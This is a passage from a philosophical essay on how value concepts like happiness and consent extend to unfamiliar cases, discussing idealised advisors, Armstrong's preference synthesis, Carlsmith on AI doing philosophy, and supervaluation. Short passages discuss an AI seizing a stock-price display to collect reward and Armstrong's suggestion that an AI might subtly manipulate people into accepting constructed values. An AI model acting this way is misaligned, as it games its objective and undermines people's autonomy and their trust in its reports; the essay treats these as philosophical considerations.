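Rosati also asked why anyone should take the advisor's advice. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and learning everything might change what you care about. You may have an ideal that your present desires don't live up to, such as becoming less jealous. Rosati thought that a theory that identifies you with your present motivations can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replied that the ideal is itself one of your motivations, so the theory can take it into account. That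 seems right about jealousy, but it doesn't guarantee that the advisor will keep the ideal, since someone who hates cruelty might get used to it after vividly imagining every cruel act in history.

Yudkowsky had a partial answer to this. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is today, and suggested trusting distant wishes more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That is probably a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, though it may not be a reason to fill our lives with it. He soon had doubts about building such rules into the starting procedure, because they might make a poor first version too hard to replace.

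The rule is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't determine how a concept applies to new cases. If remote advisors warned us against creating a billion beings without continuity of experience, we might be wise to wait. We still wouldn't know whether the beings would have been happy, and if they would have been, we would lose something good by waiting.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" raises a different problem. If your watch may be running slow, you have a good reason to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch would always be right, and charging it would be pointless. In the same way, it makes sense to give people more information if they are trying to detect what is good. But if their desires make things good, it is unclear why we shouldn't use the desires they already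 have.

The obvious reason to idealise desires is that actual desires give terrible results. Some people, for example, want to marry sweethearts who would make them miserable. Enoch replied that many different theories could match our opinions about such cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also considered the answer that people in practice give informed opinions more weight, but he thought they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something independent for those opinions to be right about. His criticism exempts philosophers who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement. This exemption is large because, as Sobel points out, many idealisers had presented their theories this way.

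Sobel's own reply compares informing someone's desires to testing which ice cream flavour she likes best. You might have her rinse her mouth between samples, change the order, and make sure that toothpaste doesn't affect the first taste. You can take these precautions without knowing which flavour she will choose or believing that one is best independently of her liking it. The precautions make sure that she is reacting to the ice cream. Information does the same for desires in general, because a desire based on a false picture of something is not, in a sense, a desire for that thing as it really is. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to produce the right answers would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to know.

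Enoch had also argued that only actual desires can keep a person's good from being alien to her. Sobel found this implausible. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because you don't yet have the desires you would form on hearing the answer. Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again discusses how theorists who base values on our responses privilege some responses over others.

 

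Sobel gives idealisers a good reason to inform people, but it doesn't explain why Firth's observer should be impartial, or why Yudkowsky's extrapolated people should have grown up further together, since neither condition gives anyone a more accurate picture of the thing being judged. His reason is also better suited to questions about what someone would like than to questions about where a concept applies. Two people could know exactly what each moment is like for a being without continuity of experience and still disagree about whether those moments add up to happiness.

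A moral realist can justify appealing to better-informed, more reflective judges because she thinks they are better at detecting independent moral facts, just as a well-charged watch is better at keeping time. But on this view the judges only report the answer, and the independent facts make it correct.

### Which idealisation?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose best guess had been a view of this kind, argued in 2021 that there are many ways to idealise a person and that choosing among them is itself a value judgment. Real people have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and idealisers want the procedure's output to define what the person values. So nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved the person's values. That test would work if values sat in one place in the brain, like a line of code, because someone could make the person smarter and check that the line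 stayed the same. But then we could read the line directly and wouldn't need to idealise the person.

Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns nearly all its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you know it would do the same to you. Does your ideal self read it? If she does, she will say it opened her eyes, but you, before reading it, may say it would corrupt her. You can disagree about this even if you both know every fact about the book and its effects.

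Full information would also require a mind very unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This version can't explain their appeal and thinks they probably aren't conscious, but suggests they are something like happiness. It says that creating a world of contented puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. It may have found the correct extension of "happiness", or it may have stopped caring about happiness and kept the word. Carlsmith doubted that there had to be an answer. After all, few people would decide whether to put down a sick dog by consulting a galaxy-sized mind that had developed from the dog's.

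Information still seems the most neutral thing to add, because it corrects mistakes that people would recognise as mistakes. A man who takes his robot puppy to the park to make it happy would stop if he knew that it felt nothing. But idealisers usually also want the procedure to make a person's conflicting values consistent, and it is hard to see how more facts alone could do that. If someone who knows some of the facts can't work out how much honesty matters compared with kindness, learning the rest may not help.

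One familiar procedure seeks reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their verdicts on cases until they fit together. Somebody has to decide how much a simple principle counts against a firm verdict. Scientists can learn how far to trust simplicity by checking whether simple theories make true predictions. If the procedure is what makes a moral answer correct, we can't run that test, and using the scientists' standard in ethics is a further choice. Somebody also has to choose whether the ideal self should be calm and how long she should think. If a thousand years of reflection would be good, a million might catch mistakes that the first thousand missed.

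### How the order of reflection can matter

A small calculation shows how two equally careful people could start with the same values and finish with different ones. Suppose someone has three commitments about happiness, and a number for how strongly she holds each:

- A (0.60): nobody can be happy without a continuous stream of experience.
- B (0.55): happiness is nothing more than pleasant experience, moment by moment.
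- C (0.58): happiness is getting what you care about.

The commitments in each pair conflict over some possible being. When she notices a conflict, she drops the weaker commitment, and her confidence in the stronger one rises by 0.05 because it has survived a challenge.

| First conflict | Second conflict | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.60) beats B (0.55) and rises to 0.65 | A (0.65) beats C (0.58) and rises to 0.70 | A |
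| A (0.60) beats C (0.58) and rises to 0.65 | A (0.65) beats B (0.55) and rises to 0.70 | A |
| C (0.58) beats B (0.55) and rises to 0.63 | C (0.63) beats A (0.60) and rises to 0.68 | C |

If she first compares A with B, she concludes that a being without continuity of experience can't be happy. If she first compares B with C, she concludes that such a being can be happy, as long as it gets what it cares about. She follows the same rule each time and makes no mistake. Even if she read the whole table before starting, she still wouldn't know which row to follow.

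We could get a unique result by removing the bonus for winning. The strongest commitment, A, would then win whatever the order. Any bonus below 0.02 has the same effect, because C could never overtake A. But the bonus isn't obviously an error. People often have good reason to be more confident in a view that has survived an objection, and without the bonus the result depends only on the strengths she started with, which may come from her upbringing.

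Fixing the order would also work. She could start with the two strongest commitments, which leads to A, or with the weakest ones, so that the leading view is compared with whichever rival does best, which leads to C. Or she could try all three orders and adopt the most common result, which is A. Each of these rules sounds reasonable, and each makes some feature of her reflection count for more than it otherwise would. She can't choose among them by which one gives the right answer about happiness, because she was using the procedure to find that answer.

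Idealisers can hope that real reflection converges better than this. Even in the example, B loses in every order, so the procedure rules something out. Carlsmith made a similar point about his own possible selves. They might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he could treat such a life as a mistake. He was also willing to tolerate some vagueness, as we do with baldness. This is probably the best reply to him, and it would be enough if the remaining answers differed only in detail, but in the example they contradict each other on whether a being can be happy.

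Perhaps people should bet on convergence anyway. If thorough reflection would lead everyone to the same answer, those who trust their present convictions will miss it, and if it wouldn't, they lose nothing by reflecting. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that only people who don't yet have firm convictions have nothing to lose. Someone who is already sure that suffering matters could lose that conviction by deferring to the results of reflection.

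Yudkowsky accepted that the starting point might matter. He wrote that different reasonable definitions of what people want might settle into different stable definitions, or might all converge on roughly the same one. He suggested that the system could survey the possibilities to see whether one stood out as best. His proposal also lets extrapolated humanity rewrite the procedure, so the programmers don't have to get everything right at first. But they still have to choose the definition used for the first extrapolation, and in the example above the first step was enough to change the outcome.

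### Extrapolating concepts instead of people

Armstrong proposed starting with value concepts and extending those, whereas coherent extrapolated volition first defines an idealised person and then adopts that person's values. Under Armstrong's approach, a program could list the candidate extensions of "rube" without knowing any psychology or even, at first, that human beings exist. Armstrong called this value extrapolation, but a wiki entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, *Value Extrapolation*, uses the phrase for what people would value in ideal circumstances.

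His main worry about idealising people was that the process might drift into what he called negative attractors, bad end states that it would tend towards and then not leave. He thought a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal had less of this problem.

Such a drift could start with a woman who loses sleep over other people's misfortunes and wishes they upset her slightly less. A procedure that makes her more like the person she wants to be will reduce her distress. She sleeps better, but some news still upsets her, so she makes the same wish again. After fifty rounds she doesn't care what happens to anyone, although each version of her approved of the next and the last has no regrets.

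Letting the original woman veto any version she finds appalling would prevent this, but such a veto could also block moral improvement. A slaveholder in 1800 might have been appalled by a version of himself who thought slavery a crime, and Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to reveal which of our ordinary practices we would come to see that way. A useful veto would have to stop the woman's drift and allow the slaveholder's improvement. Most of us can tell the two apart, but we use our views about compassion and slavery to do it.

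Extending concepts avoids some of this, because we can check each new rule against the verdicts people gave in the original cases, as Armstrong advised. A rule on which nobody's suffering matters would fail that check. But several rules will usually pass, as they did with the red furred cube, so somebody still has to choose among them, and it remains unclear whether that should be people as they are or people as they might become.

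Idealisers also need extended concepts. Armstrong pointed out that coherent extrapolated volition needs a solution to the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols such as "person" to things in the world. A program that extrapolates Fred needs criteria for what counts as Fred knowing or wishing for something, in a mind that may work very differently from his. People learned the words "know" and "wish" from ordinary human minds, so these concepts can splinter too. If the extrapolated Fred had no continuous stream of experience, we would need to decide whether he could wish for anything before we could ask him whether beings like himself can be happy.

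## Can people's own standards for extending their values supply it?

The woman with three commitments about happiness reached different conclusions depending on which two she compared first. The procedure didn't specify where to start, but she may have her own view. Perhaps she thinks people should begin with their firmest convictions, or distrusts any conclusion that depends on the order. These are meta-preferences, and most people have some, such as wanting to be more generous or more consistent. So someone could accept that no extension of "happiness" is correct in itself and still say that one is right for her, because her own standards lead to it.

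### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong developed this idea in a 2019 research agenda for turning one person's preferences at one time into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. The system needs these assumptions because, as Armstrong and Mindermann had shown, it can't distinguish what people want from their mistakes by using behaviour alone.

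Armstrong's main assumption was that preferences exist inside people's mental models. When someone thinks "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged", she pictures two situations that differ in one respect and prefers one of them. He called this a partial preference, since it ignores nearly everything else in the world. Its weight is how strongly she feels it. He admitted that we choose to count these thoughts as her preferences and that "the universe does not compel us to do so".

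Nobody has enough of these thoughts at one moment, so the process also includes the ones she would have if someone asked her a question. Because questions can create preferences, Armstrong allowed only short ones that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. For example, you could ask her to imagine that her family lives in space, but you couldn't spend an hour describing how wonderful it is there.

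The process then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Some concepts can't be extended intact. People who want "natural" products often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and Armstrong suggested extending those three ideas instead. He also gave less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations. If a plant were conscious, for example, it might not be a plant in the sense we had in mind.

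When preferences conflict, the process adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong expected this to produce compromises, since people's preferences are rarely complete opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. A weak meta-preference, such as a vague wish to live by some formal standard, need not override a strong ordinary preference, such as love for a particular person. People can also have meta-preferences about the process itself. For example, a philosopher might want simple preferences to count for more.

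Armstrong aimed for an adequate result and didn't claim it would be unique. He thought that looking for an elegant one could even be dangerous, because it might mean sacrificing things people really care about. He knew the process could be carried out in many ways and hoped that all of them would avoid disaster. If a bad extrapolation started to favour killing everyone, for instance, the person's strong preference against that should push it back. He insisted that the process constructs the utility function, and he thought it highly dangerous to assume there was one to discover.

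That is a sensible standard for avoiding disasters, but it doesn't settle how to extend a concept. Two utility functions can both rate killing everyone as terrible and still differ on whether to create beings without continuity of experience. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, raised a similar problem when the agenda appeared. He valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could determine this either. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but said the problem belonged to the earlier stage of symbol grounding. But if what counts as conscious has to be settled at that stage, much of the extension will be fixed before the person's meta-preferences have any influence.

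### Who sets the weight?

Suppose a program can predict almost without error what a woman would agree to. While she is asleep, her neighbour asks it whether she would lend him her car. It predicts that she would, and he drives off. Did she consent?

On extension X of "consent", a sufficiently reliable prediction that she would agree counts, as well as an actual yes. On extension Y, only an actual yes counts. The two rules agree about every old case, because nobody's guesses were ever reliable enough to satisfy X. Say the woman gives X a weight of 0.6 and Y a weight of 0.4. She also has a meta-preference for treating like cases alike. She wouldn't say that a neighbour had her consent just because he guessed her wishes correctly, so this meta-preference adds some weight w to Y. Y wins if

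0.4 + w > 0.6

which means that w has to be greater than 0.2.

| w | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | She consented |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | A tie |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | She did not consent |

The woman can rate how much consistency matters to her, perhaps as 5 out of 10, but a programmer has to convert that rating into a value for w. If each point adds 0.03, w is 0.15 and she consented, but if each point adds 0.05, w is 0.25 and she didn't. She has no opinion about the conversion rate, so whoever sets it decides whether the neighbour had her consent.

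Armstrong's caution about unfamiliar cases also affects the result. If the process halves the weights of X and Y because the case is so strange, they become 0.3 and 0.2, and w only has to exceed 0.1. A rule meant to make the process careful has given her general principle twice as much influence. We could restore the original threshold by halving w too, but she didn't make that decision either.

Armstrong thought a person's own mental exchange rate should ultimately determine how her preferences combine. This works if she has one, and someone who regularly decides whether to walk in the rain or pay for a bus probably has a rough exchange rate between money and staying dry. But if she has never had to weigh consistency against her first impression of what consent is, the process will have to use an invented one. Armstrong knew that designers might end up overriding the person's standards with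 their own. He thought this might be inevitable, because most people haven't thought much about how to combine their preferences, and he asked designers at least to notice when they were doing it.

The weight doesn't always matter. If the woman had started with 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, w would have to exceed 0.8 to change the result, so we wouldn't need to choose it very carefully. The choice matters most when a case has some of a concept's usual features and lacks others. In the kidney studies, people were least consistent about cases like these.

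### Standards can splinter too

The woman's principle about like cases also came from old cases. In those, a neighbour's guess was both unreliable and made by someone other than her. The program's prediction is reliable, but it doesn't come from her either. If cases are alike when the same person agrees, the prediction is like the neighbour's guess, and the principle supports Y. If they are alike when the evidence of her wishes is equally good, the prediction is more like a note in her own handwriting, and the principle supports X.

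On the second reading, X scores 0.6 + w and Y scores 0.4, so X scores higher no matter how much she cares about consistency. She could look for a further standard for deciding which similarities matter. But she will have learned that standard from ordinary cases too, and it may also have several extensions.

Armstrong noticed a different problem with applying standards to themselves. The preference "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so a process that favors simplicity might keep strengthening it. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. He dealt with such loops by ordering meta-preferences so that each applies only to those below it, and by always starting from a default method that the meta-preferences could then modify. This stops the loops, but it also means that the first step doesn't come from the person's own standards.

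A person may also reject the result. Armstrong thought almost everyone has at least a weak tendency to refuse values just because someone else imposes them. If a machine told us "this is what you really prefer", we would almost inevitably answer no. He wasn't sure what should happen then, but he suggested people might accept the result more readily if they had helped to construct it.

### Whose standards?

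Even if the process worked perfectly for one woman, her neighbours might have different standards. Suppose five people start with 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. The meta-preference about like cases adds some amount w to Y, which is 0.15 for three of them and 0.4 for the other two. If they vote, X wins by three to two. If we average their values of w, we get 0.25, which raises Y to 0.65, and Y wins. Some people will think a vote is fairer because nobody should count for more just by having stronger feelings, while others will say that stronger feelings ought to count for more. So the group disagrees about consent, about how much consistency matters, and about how to resolve disagreements.

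Armstrong treated combining people's utility functions as a separate problem from building one person's. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding them up, weighted by intensity, and points out that many preferences are about what other people do or experience. Someone may badly want everyone to share her religion, for example. In the agenda, Armstrong suggested first removing preferences that are hostile to other people. He also left open whether the total should cover all of humanity, all sentient beings or even all physical entities, a choice that requires taking a moral position.

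He also accepted that an accurate synthesis of a bigot's preferences would be bigoted. The process would remove preferences that depend on factual errors, such as a belief that trees can think, but keep cruel ones if the person was really cruel. We can therefore use a person's standards to learn what she values, but they don't give others a reason to accept those values.

### How closely do people keep their values?

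This assumes that people have ways of extending their values that preserve them. Armstrong discussed whether they do in an online exchange about contraception. For most of history, people who enjoyed sex also risked having children, and many valued sex and having children as parts of one thing. Contraception separated the two. Most people today would probably say that those who used it kept their real values, but some strongly disagree. Armstrong thought that people surveyed before contraception existed would have given mixed answers. In his view, people kept part of what they had valued and later called that part their true values.

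Armstrong compared this with an AI system that runs a company and gets a reward whenever the displayed stock price rises. While the system is weak, it can raise the displayed price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the display and gets the reward without helping the company. He said this was a perfectly correct extrapolation of the reward function, which had not changed.

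His correspondent objected that human desires come from many kinds of past learning, and that using contraception isn't at all like seizing a stock price display. He thought people handle changes in their concepts well, so researchers should find out how they learn to do it. Armstrong agreed that people have some skill at this, as well as many failings. But he doubted that their method would still work at the level of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

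Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, offers a useful test for whether someone has changed a value or kept it, which is whether they could reasonably have come to a different view. Her character Clara thought that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later decided that it also ruled out misleading people without saying anything false. Ammann counts this as a real change because Clara could reasonably have decided instead that white lies are acceptable, or that it matters whether a person is honest willingly or only out of duty. If her later view had been inevitable, she would only have been developing a value she already had.

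Clara's own standards supply a single extension of "honesty" only if her development was inevitable in this sense. Ammann doubts that development is usually inevitable, because a limited mind can't already contain an attitude to everything it might come across. That reason isn't enough by itself, since a general intention can cover things nobody has thought of, as the landowner's did. But Ammann also describes a child who hates all violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. Either view would be an intelligible continuation of the same attitude, and which one the child reaches could depend on the books the child reads.

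### Caring how it is done

Perhaps people can reasonably want their concepts extended in their own way, even if that way isn't uniquely correct and they can't say exactly what it is. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, defends this position in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay from early 2026. He sees philosophy partly as the way people extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, by seeking reflective equilibrium. AI systems will have to do this often, because they will face decisions quite unlike the ones people are used to.

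Carlsmith isn't sure there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. Different value systems may give different answers, and so may different ways of extending the same one. For example, two doctors who think it wrong to experiment on patients without their consent could agree about every adult patient they ever treated, but disagree about pigs. One thinks the rule protects anyone who can suffer, so it covers pigs. The other thinks it protects the ability to make decisions about one's own life, and doubts that pigs have that ability.

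He suggests that we may care about one way of answering "not because it is objectively correct, but because it is, in some sense, 'ours.'" Caring in this way isn't odd. A Welsh speaker can want her grandchildren to speak Welsh without thinking it more correct than English. But speaking Welsh doesn't hurt anybody, while researchers may cut open a pig because of a method of reasoning that the pig had no say in. If the only defence of the method is that it's ours, that seems a poor reason for what happens to the pig.

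Carlsmith could answer that our way of doing ethics includes asking whether we have been unfair to outsiders. He does say that good philosophy sometimes revises a practice, as when a person who used to eat meat comes to think it wrong. On his view, we can criticise our treatment of pigs, but we do so by our own standards. A moral realist will object that when we worry about pigs, we seem to be worrying that we have made a mistake, and learning that we had reasoned exactly as people like us do would not reassure us.

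If the method does depend on human psychology, teaching it to an AI system will be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. Carlsmith argues that an AI system needs both the *capability* to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the *disposition* to do it. A clerk who can predict every ruling a judge would make has the capability to reason like her, but he may still decide cases differently if he becomes a judge himself. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, so he considers disposition the main challenge. He adds that the earlier systems people use in safety research might still not acquire the capability soon enough.

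Both halves depend on what people would endorse on reflection, and Carlsmith recognises that different people might endorse different things. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the familiar question of whose wishes an AI system should serve. He takes no strong stand on either, beyond assuming that the answer is a person or a group of people.

He doesn't think an AI system has to match us exactly. It might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", extend it by a slightly inhuman "schmilosophy", and still behave honestly wherever it matters. This is more likely if it treats honesty as a limit on its actions rather than something to maximise, since maximising tends to push a concept towards its strangest cases. An AI system also doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and in many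 less obvious cases it could ask us.

### When asking changes the answer

Carlsmith's main example of a case where asking may fail is manipulation. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. People have mostly had to judge speakers who had a limited ability to predict how their listeners would react. A very capable AI system might predict and control our reactions far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers. Almost everything it said could then raise the question of whether it was manipulating us.

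Suppose a system reminds a man to take his blood pressure pills. Mentioning his late father would get him to take them, but the system has to judge whether that would be manipulative. It predicts that he would say yes to "Shall I remind you why your health matters to your family?" and no to "May I bring up your father's death to get you to take your pills?" Both questions describe the plan truthfully. The choice of question determines his answer, so the system needs a standard for what counts as manipulation before it can ask him.

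Asking which question he would prefer raises the same problem, because that question has to be phrased somehow too. If the system tossed a coin, chance would determine his answer instead of the system. The system would probably do best to show him both descriptions and give him a few days to think. That seems good enough for a decision about blood pressure pills, but Carlsmith gives two other reasons why an AI system may be unable to ask. There may not be time, or the situation may be too complicated for any human to understand, as when a superintelligence has to judge an interaction with a million bots and can't explain it to a person.

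Armstrong intended his short questions to limit this kind of influence, and he thought there were ways to remove a system's incentive to rig the answers. That would help if the system had an incentive to get a particular answer. But the system with the pills may have no incentive to get the man to say yes or no, and it still can't find a wording that doesn't influence his answer.

Armstrong also suggested that if the constructed values were safe enough, we might want the AI system to subtly manipulate people into accepting them, because people would otherwise rebel. A reader asked why the system shouldn't just let people change their minds, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. Most people would probably side with the reader. But someone who thought the system was only helping people see what they already valued might deny that it was manipulation.

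Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation by AI systems could be a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. He is willing to leave some difficult questions, such as how to govern space colonisation, until better AI systems can help with them. He worries that the question of manipulation can't wait, because the systems we ask for help will already be able to manipulate us.

### Is there a correct method after all?

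If philosophy has correct methods, AI systems could use the methods that any capable reasoner would, and wouldn't need to learn peculiarly human ones. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) suggests that such methods may exist. When a machine-learning system meets an input unlike its training data, it tends to extrapolate more or less at random. People, however, sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused, for example when they wonder whether insects matter morally. Dai writes that they can potentially extend what they know "in a principled or correct way" by reasoning philosophically.

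He compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final answer is right, but nobody watching can tell whether it will revise again. This would explain how there could be a correct answer about happiness even though philosophers have argued for centuries without settling it. But their arguments would look the same if there were no correct answer and the revisions never ended.

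Wei Dai doubts that machine learning can easily copy the process. Philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both. A system might learn from examples how to evaluate arguments, but there are few examples of people coming up with important new arguments, and the gradual changes happen inside people's heads. This is a problem for Carlsmith too, since our own way of doing philosophy would be hard to copy whether or not it is correct. Wei Dai replied to the essay in January 2026, saying it understated the difficulties. He feared that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while remaining bad at philosophy, and that it could then be too late to stop.

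Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy is more encouraging. According to the 2026 online post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can go through it together and find the faulty line. But the two doctors may have no such error to find, since each may be reasoning well from a different idea of what the rule about consent was protecting.

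Others hope to spell out the method itself. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes formalising the mental algorithms by which people divide a subject into higher-level concepts. A program that could do this might well show that "consent" combines an actual yes with good evidence of what a person wants. But that would not settle which of the two the neighbour with the car needed.

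In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that people already know things nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. Evolution didn't select us for knowing such things, but it gave us a general ability to reason, and AI systems might acquire one too. If moral truths depend on our own attitudes, he thinks AI systems would find them even more easily, because they could check what we would care about in given conditions. But somebody would have to choose those conditions first.

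In one plan he describes, human philosophers would train AI systems to be somewhat better at philosophy than themselves, and those systems would train the next generation. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The judges would grade the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this process may not converge on a single view, because the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Another danger, raised in a Forethought podcast, is that people may lock in something mediocre if they reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them.

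The plan he considers most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. People would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more weight to intuitions about particular cases or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put moral questions to the one that did best.

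This would expose many kinds of bad reasoning. But two systems might forecast equally well and still disagree about the pigs, because one gives more weight to a firm intuition that hurting them is wrong and the other to a simple principle about consent. A reader objected that ethics may need different methods from forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog, who had allowed for that in his post, replied that people should also test the systems on moral questions where we are already confident of the answer. That would rule out a system that approved of torture, but both systems in the example could pass.

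He also proposes looking for agreement among systems that reason very differently. If they reach the same conclusion, that is some evidence that it's true, though the evidence is weaker if they all learned their moral intuitions from human writing, as he expects. If they continue to disagree, we won't know whether some of them are mistaken or whether the question has no correct answer.

One of Wei Dai's readers suggested that he might be confusing uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between ways of reasoning that can't be combined. The two feel much the same, but an uncertain person can hand the question to a better reasoner and wait for the answer, whereas an undecided person gets back a decision that she might not have made herself. Another reader concluded that if philosophy has no right method, people have all the more reason to work out which methods they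 endorse before they delegate the work to something smarter.

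## Can a concept rule out some extensions without selecting one?

Someone may be unsure whether a being without continuity of experience could be happy, yet have no doubt about whether a statue could be. Armstrong treated the two cases this way. The contrast suggests a middle position between discovering an extension and choosing one freely, in which some extensions of "happiness" are wrong, several are permissible, and none of the permissible ones is more correct than the others.

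### Supervaluation

Supervaluation, a theory philosophers developed for vague words such as "red" and "bald", fits the middle position well. It starts from a word's admissible extensions, meaning the precise extensions it could have without anyone misusing it. A verdict is determinate if it holds on every admissible extension, and the matter is indeterminate if it holds on only some.

The three commitments of the woman whose conclusions depended on where she started give us three extensions of "happy". We can test them on a statue, a contented person, and a mind that enjoys every moment, forgets it within ten seconds, and wants only for the present moment to be pleasant.

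| Someone is happy if she has | Statue | Contented person | Mind without lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experiences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasant experiences that memory connects to the day before | No | Yes | No |
| What she cares about | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Overall** | Determinately not happy | Determinately happy | Indeterminate |

Even in the last column, the concept rules out some claims. "Either this mind is happy or it isn't" is true on all three extensions, so it is determinately true, although neither half is determinately true. The extensions also agree about some comparisons. For example, if this mind is happy, then so is another that is just like it but remembers everything. It would be a mistake to call the first mind happy and deny that the second is, even though either answer about the first is permissible.

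Counting extensions doesn't give a stable measure of how happy the mind is, or of how true it is that the mind is happy. Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, defines a claim's degree of truth as the share of admissible extensions on which it is true. By that definition, it is two-thirds true that the mind is happy. But if we divide the memory extension into three, which require memory of an hour, a day and a week, there are five extensions, and the mind is happy on two of them. The degree of truth drops from 67% to 40%, although neither the mind nor the concept has changed. To get a stable number, somebody has to decide how much weight each group of extensions deserves.

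### Which extensions are admissible?

Williams discards extensions that get clear cases wrong. He also discards those that break obvious connections between unclear cases, such as one that calls a borderline patch red but denies that a redder patch is red.

The rule that counts every statue finished after next year as happy passes the first test, so we need the second to rule it out. It fails the second if we accept that two statues that differ only in their date are either both happy or both not. But to accept this, we must already think that dates are irrelevant to happiness, while leaving open whether memory is relevant. We can use supervaluation to work out what follows from that judgment, but not to make it.

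The boundary between admissible and inadmissible extensions is also vague. Suppose an extension of the concept of happiness requires memories going back at least n days. It may be admissible if n is 1, but if n is 10,000, it implies that nobody under 27 has ever been happy, which contradicts many accepted verdicts. Somewhere in between, the extensions stop being admissible, but it is hard to believe that one particular day makes the difference. A requirement of thirty days would exclude newborn babies and some people with amnesia, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a clear mistake.

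It will therefore sometimes be unclear whether a verdict is determinate. A cheerful man whose memory goes back only two weeks is determinately happy if the thirty-day extension is inadmissible, and otherwise he isn't. A defender of supervaluation can accept this, since "admissible" may be vague, like other words, and we don't need a sharp boundary to know that the 10,000-day rule is wrong. But anyone who has to list the admissible extensions before making a decision will have to include the thirty-day rule or leave it out.

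### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have precise boundaries. On this view, called epistemicism, some exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but we can't know what it is. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) quotes his explanation of why we can't. Someone who says that being bald means having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp might be right, but only by luck, so he wouldn't know it. If people had used "bald" very slightly differently, the limit would have been 3,831, and he would have said the same thing and been wrong.

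If "happy" works like this, there is a fact about how much memory happiness requires, and at most one of the three extensions in the table is correct. "Indeterminate" would then mean only that nobody can tell which. The middle position would be false, although it would still be a fair description of what people can find out.

This explanation works better for baldness than for morality. Schoenfield imagines a woman who has agonised with her partner over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist then brings them data on how their community uses the word "permissible". If the word's boundary depended so finely on usage, they could in principle settle their question by analysing the data. Schoenfield finds this implausible, especially if moral facts are independent of what people say.

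Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, reaches a similar conclusion from Moral Twin Earth. If "permissible" refers to the same thing on two planets that use the word very differently, then its reference surely stays the same through tiny changes in usage. But Williamson needs tiny changes to move the boundary, because that is how he explains why nobody can know where it lies. Hawthorne (2022), however, argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that various recent arguments against applying epistemicism to morality fail.

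"Happy" seems to fall between "bald" and "permissible". If a few more people called cheerful amnesiacs happy, the word's boundary might well move. But it would be strange if this also changed how much reason we had to create minds without memory. So even if the word has a sharp boundary, it may not be what we want to know about.

### Vagueness in morality itself

Schoenfield draws a different conclusion from cases like Cheryl's. She argues that if moral realism is true and morality is vague, then the vagueness is in moral reality, not just in our language or knowledge. Philosophers call this ontic vagueness.

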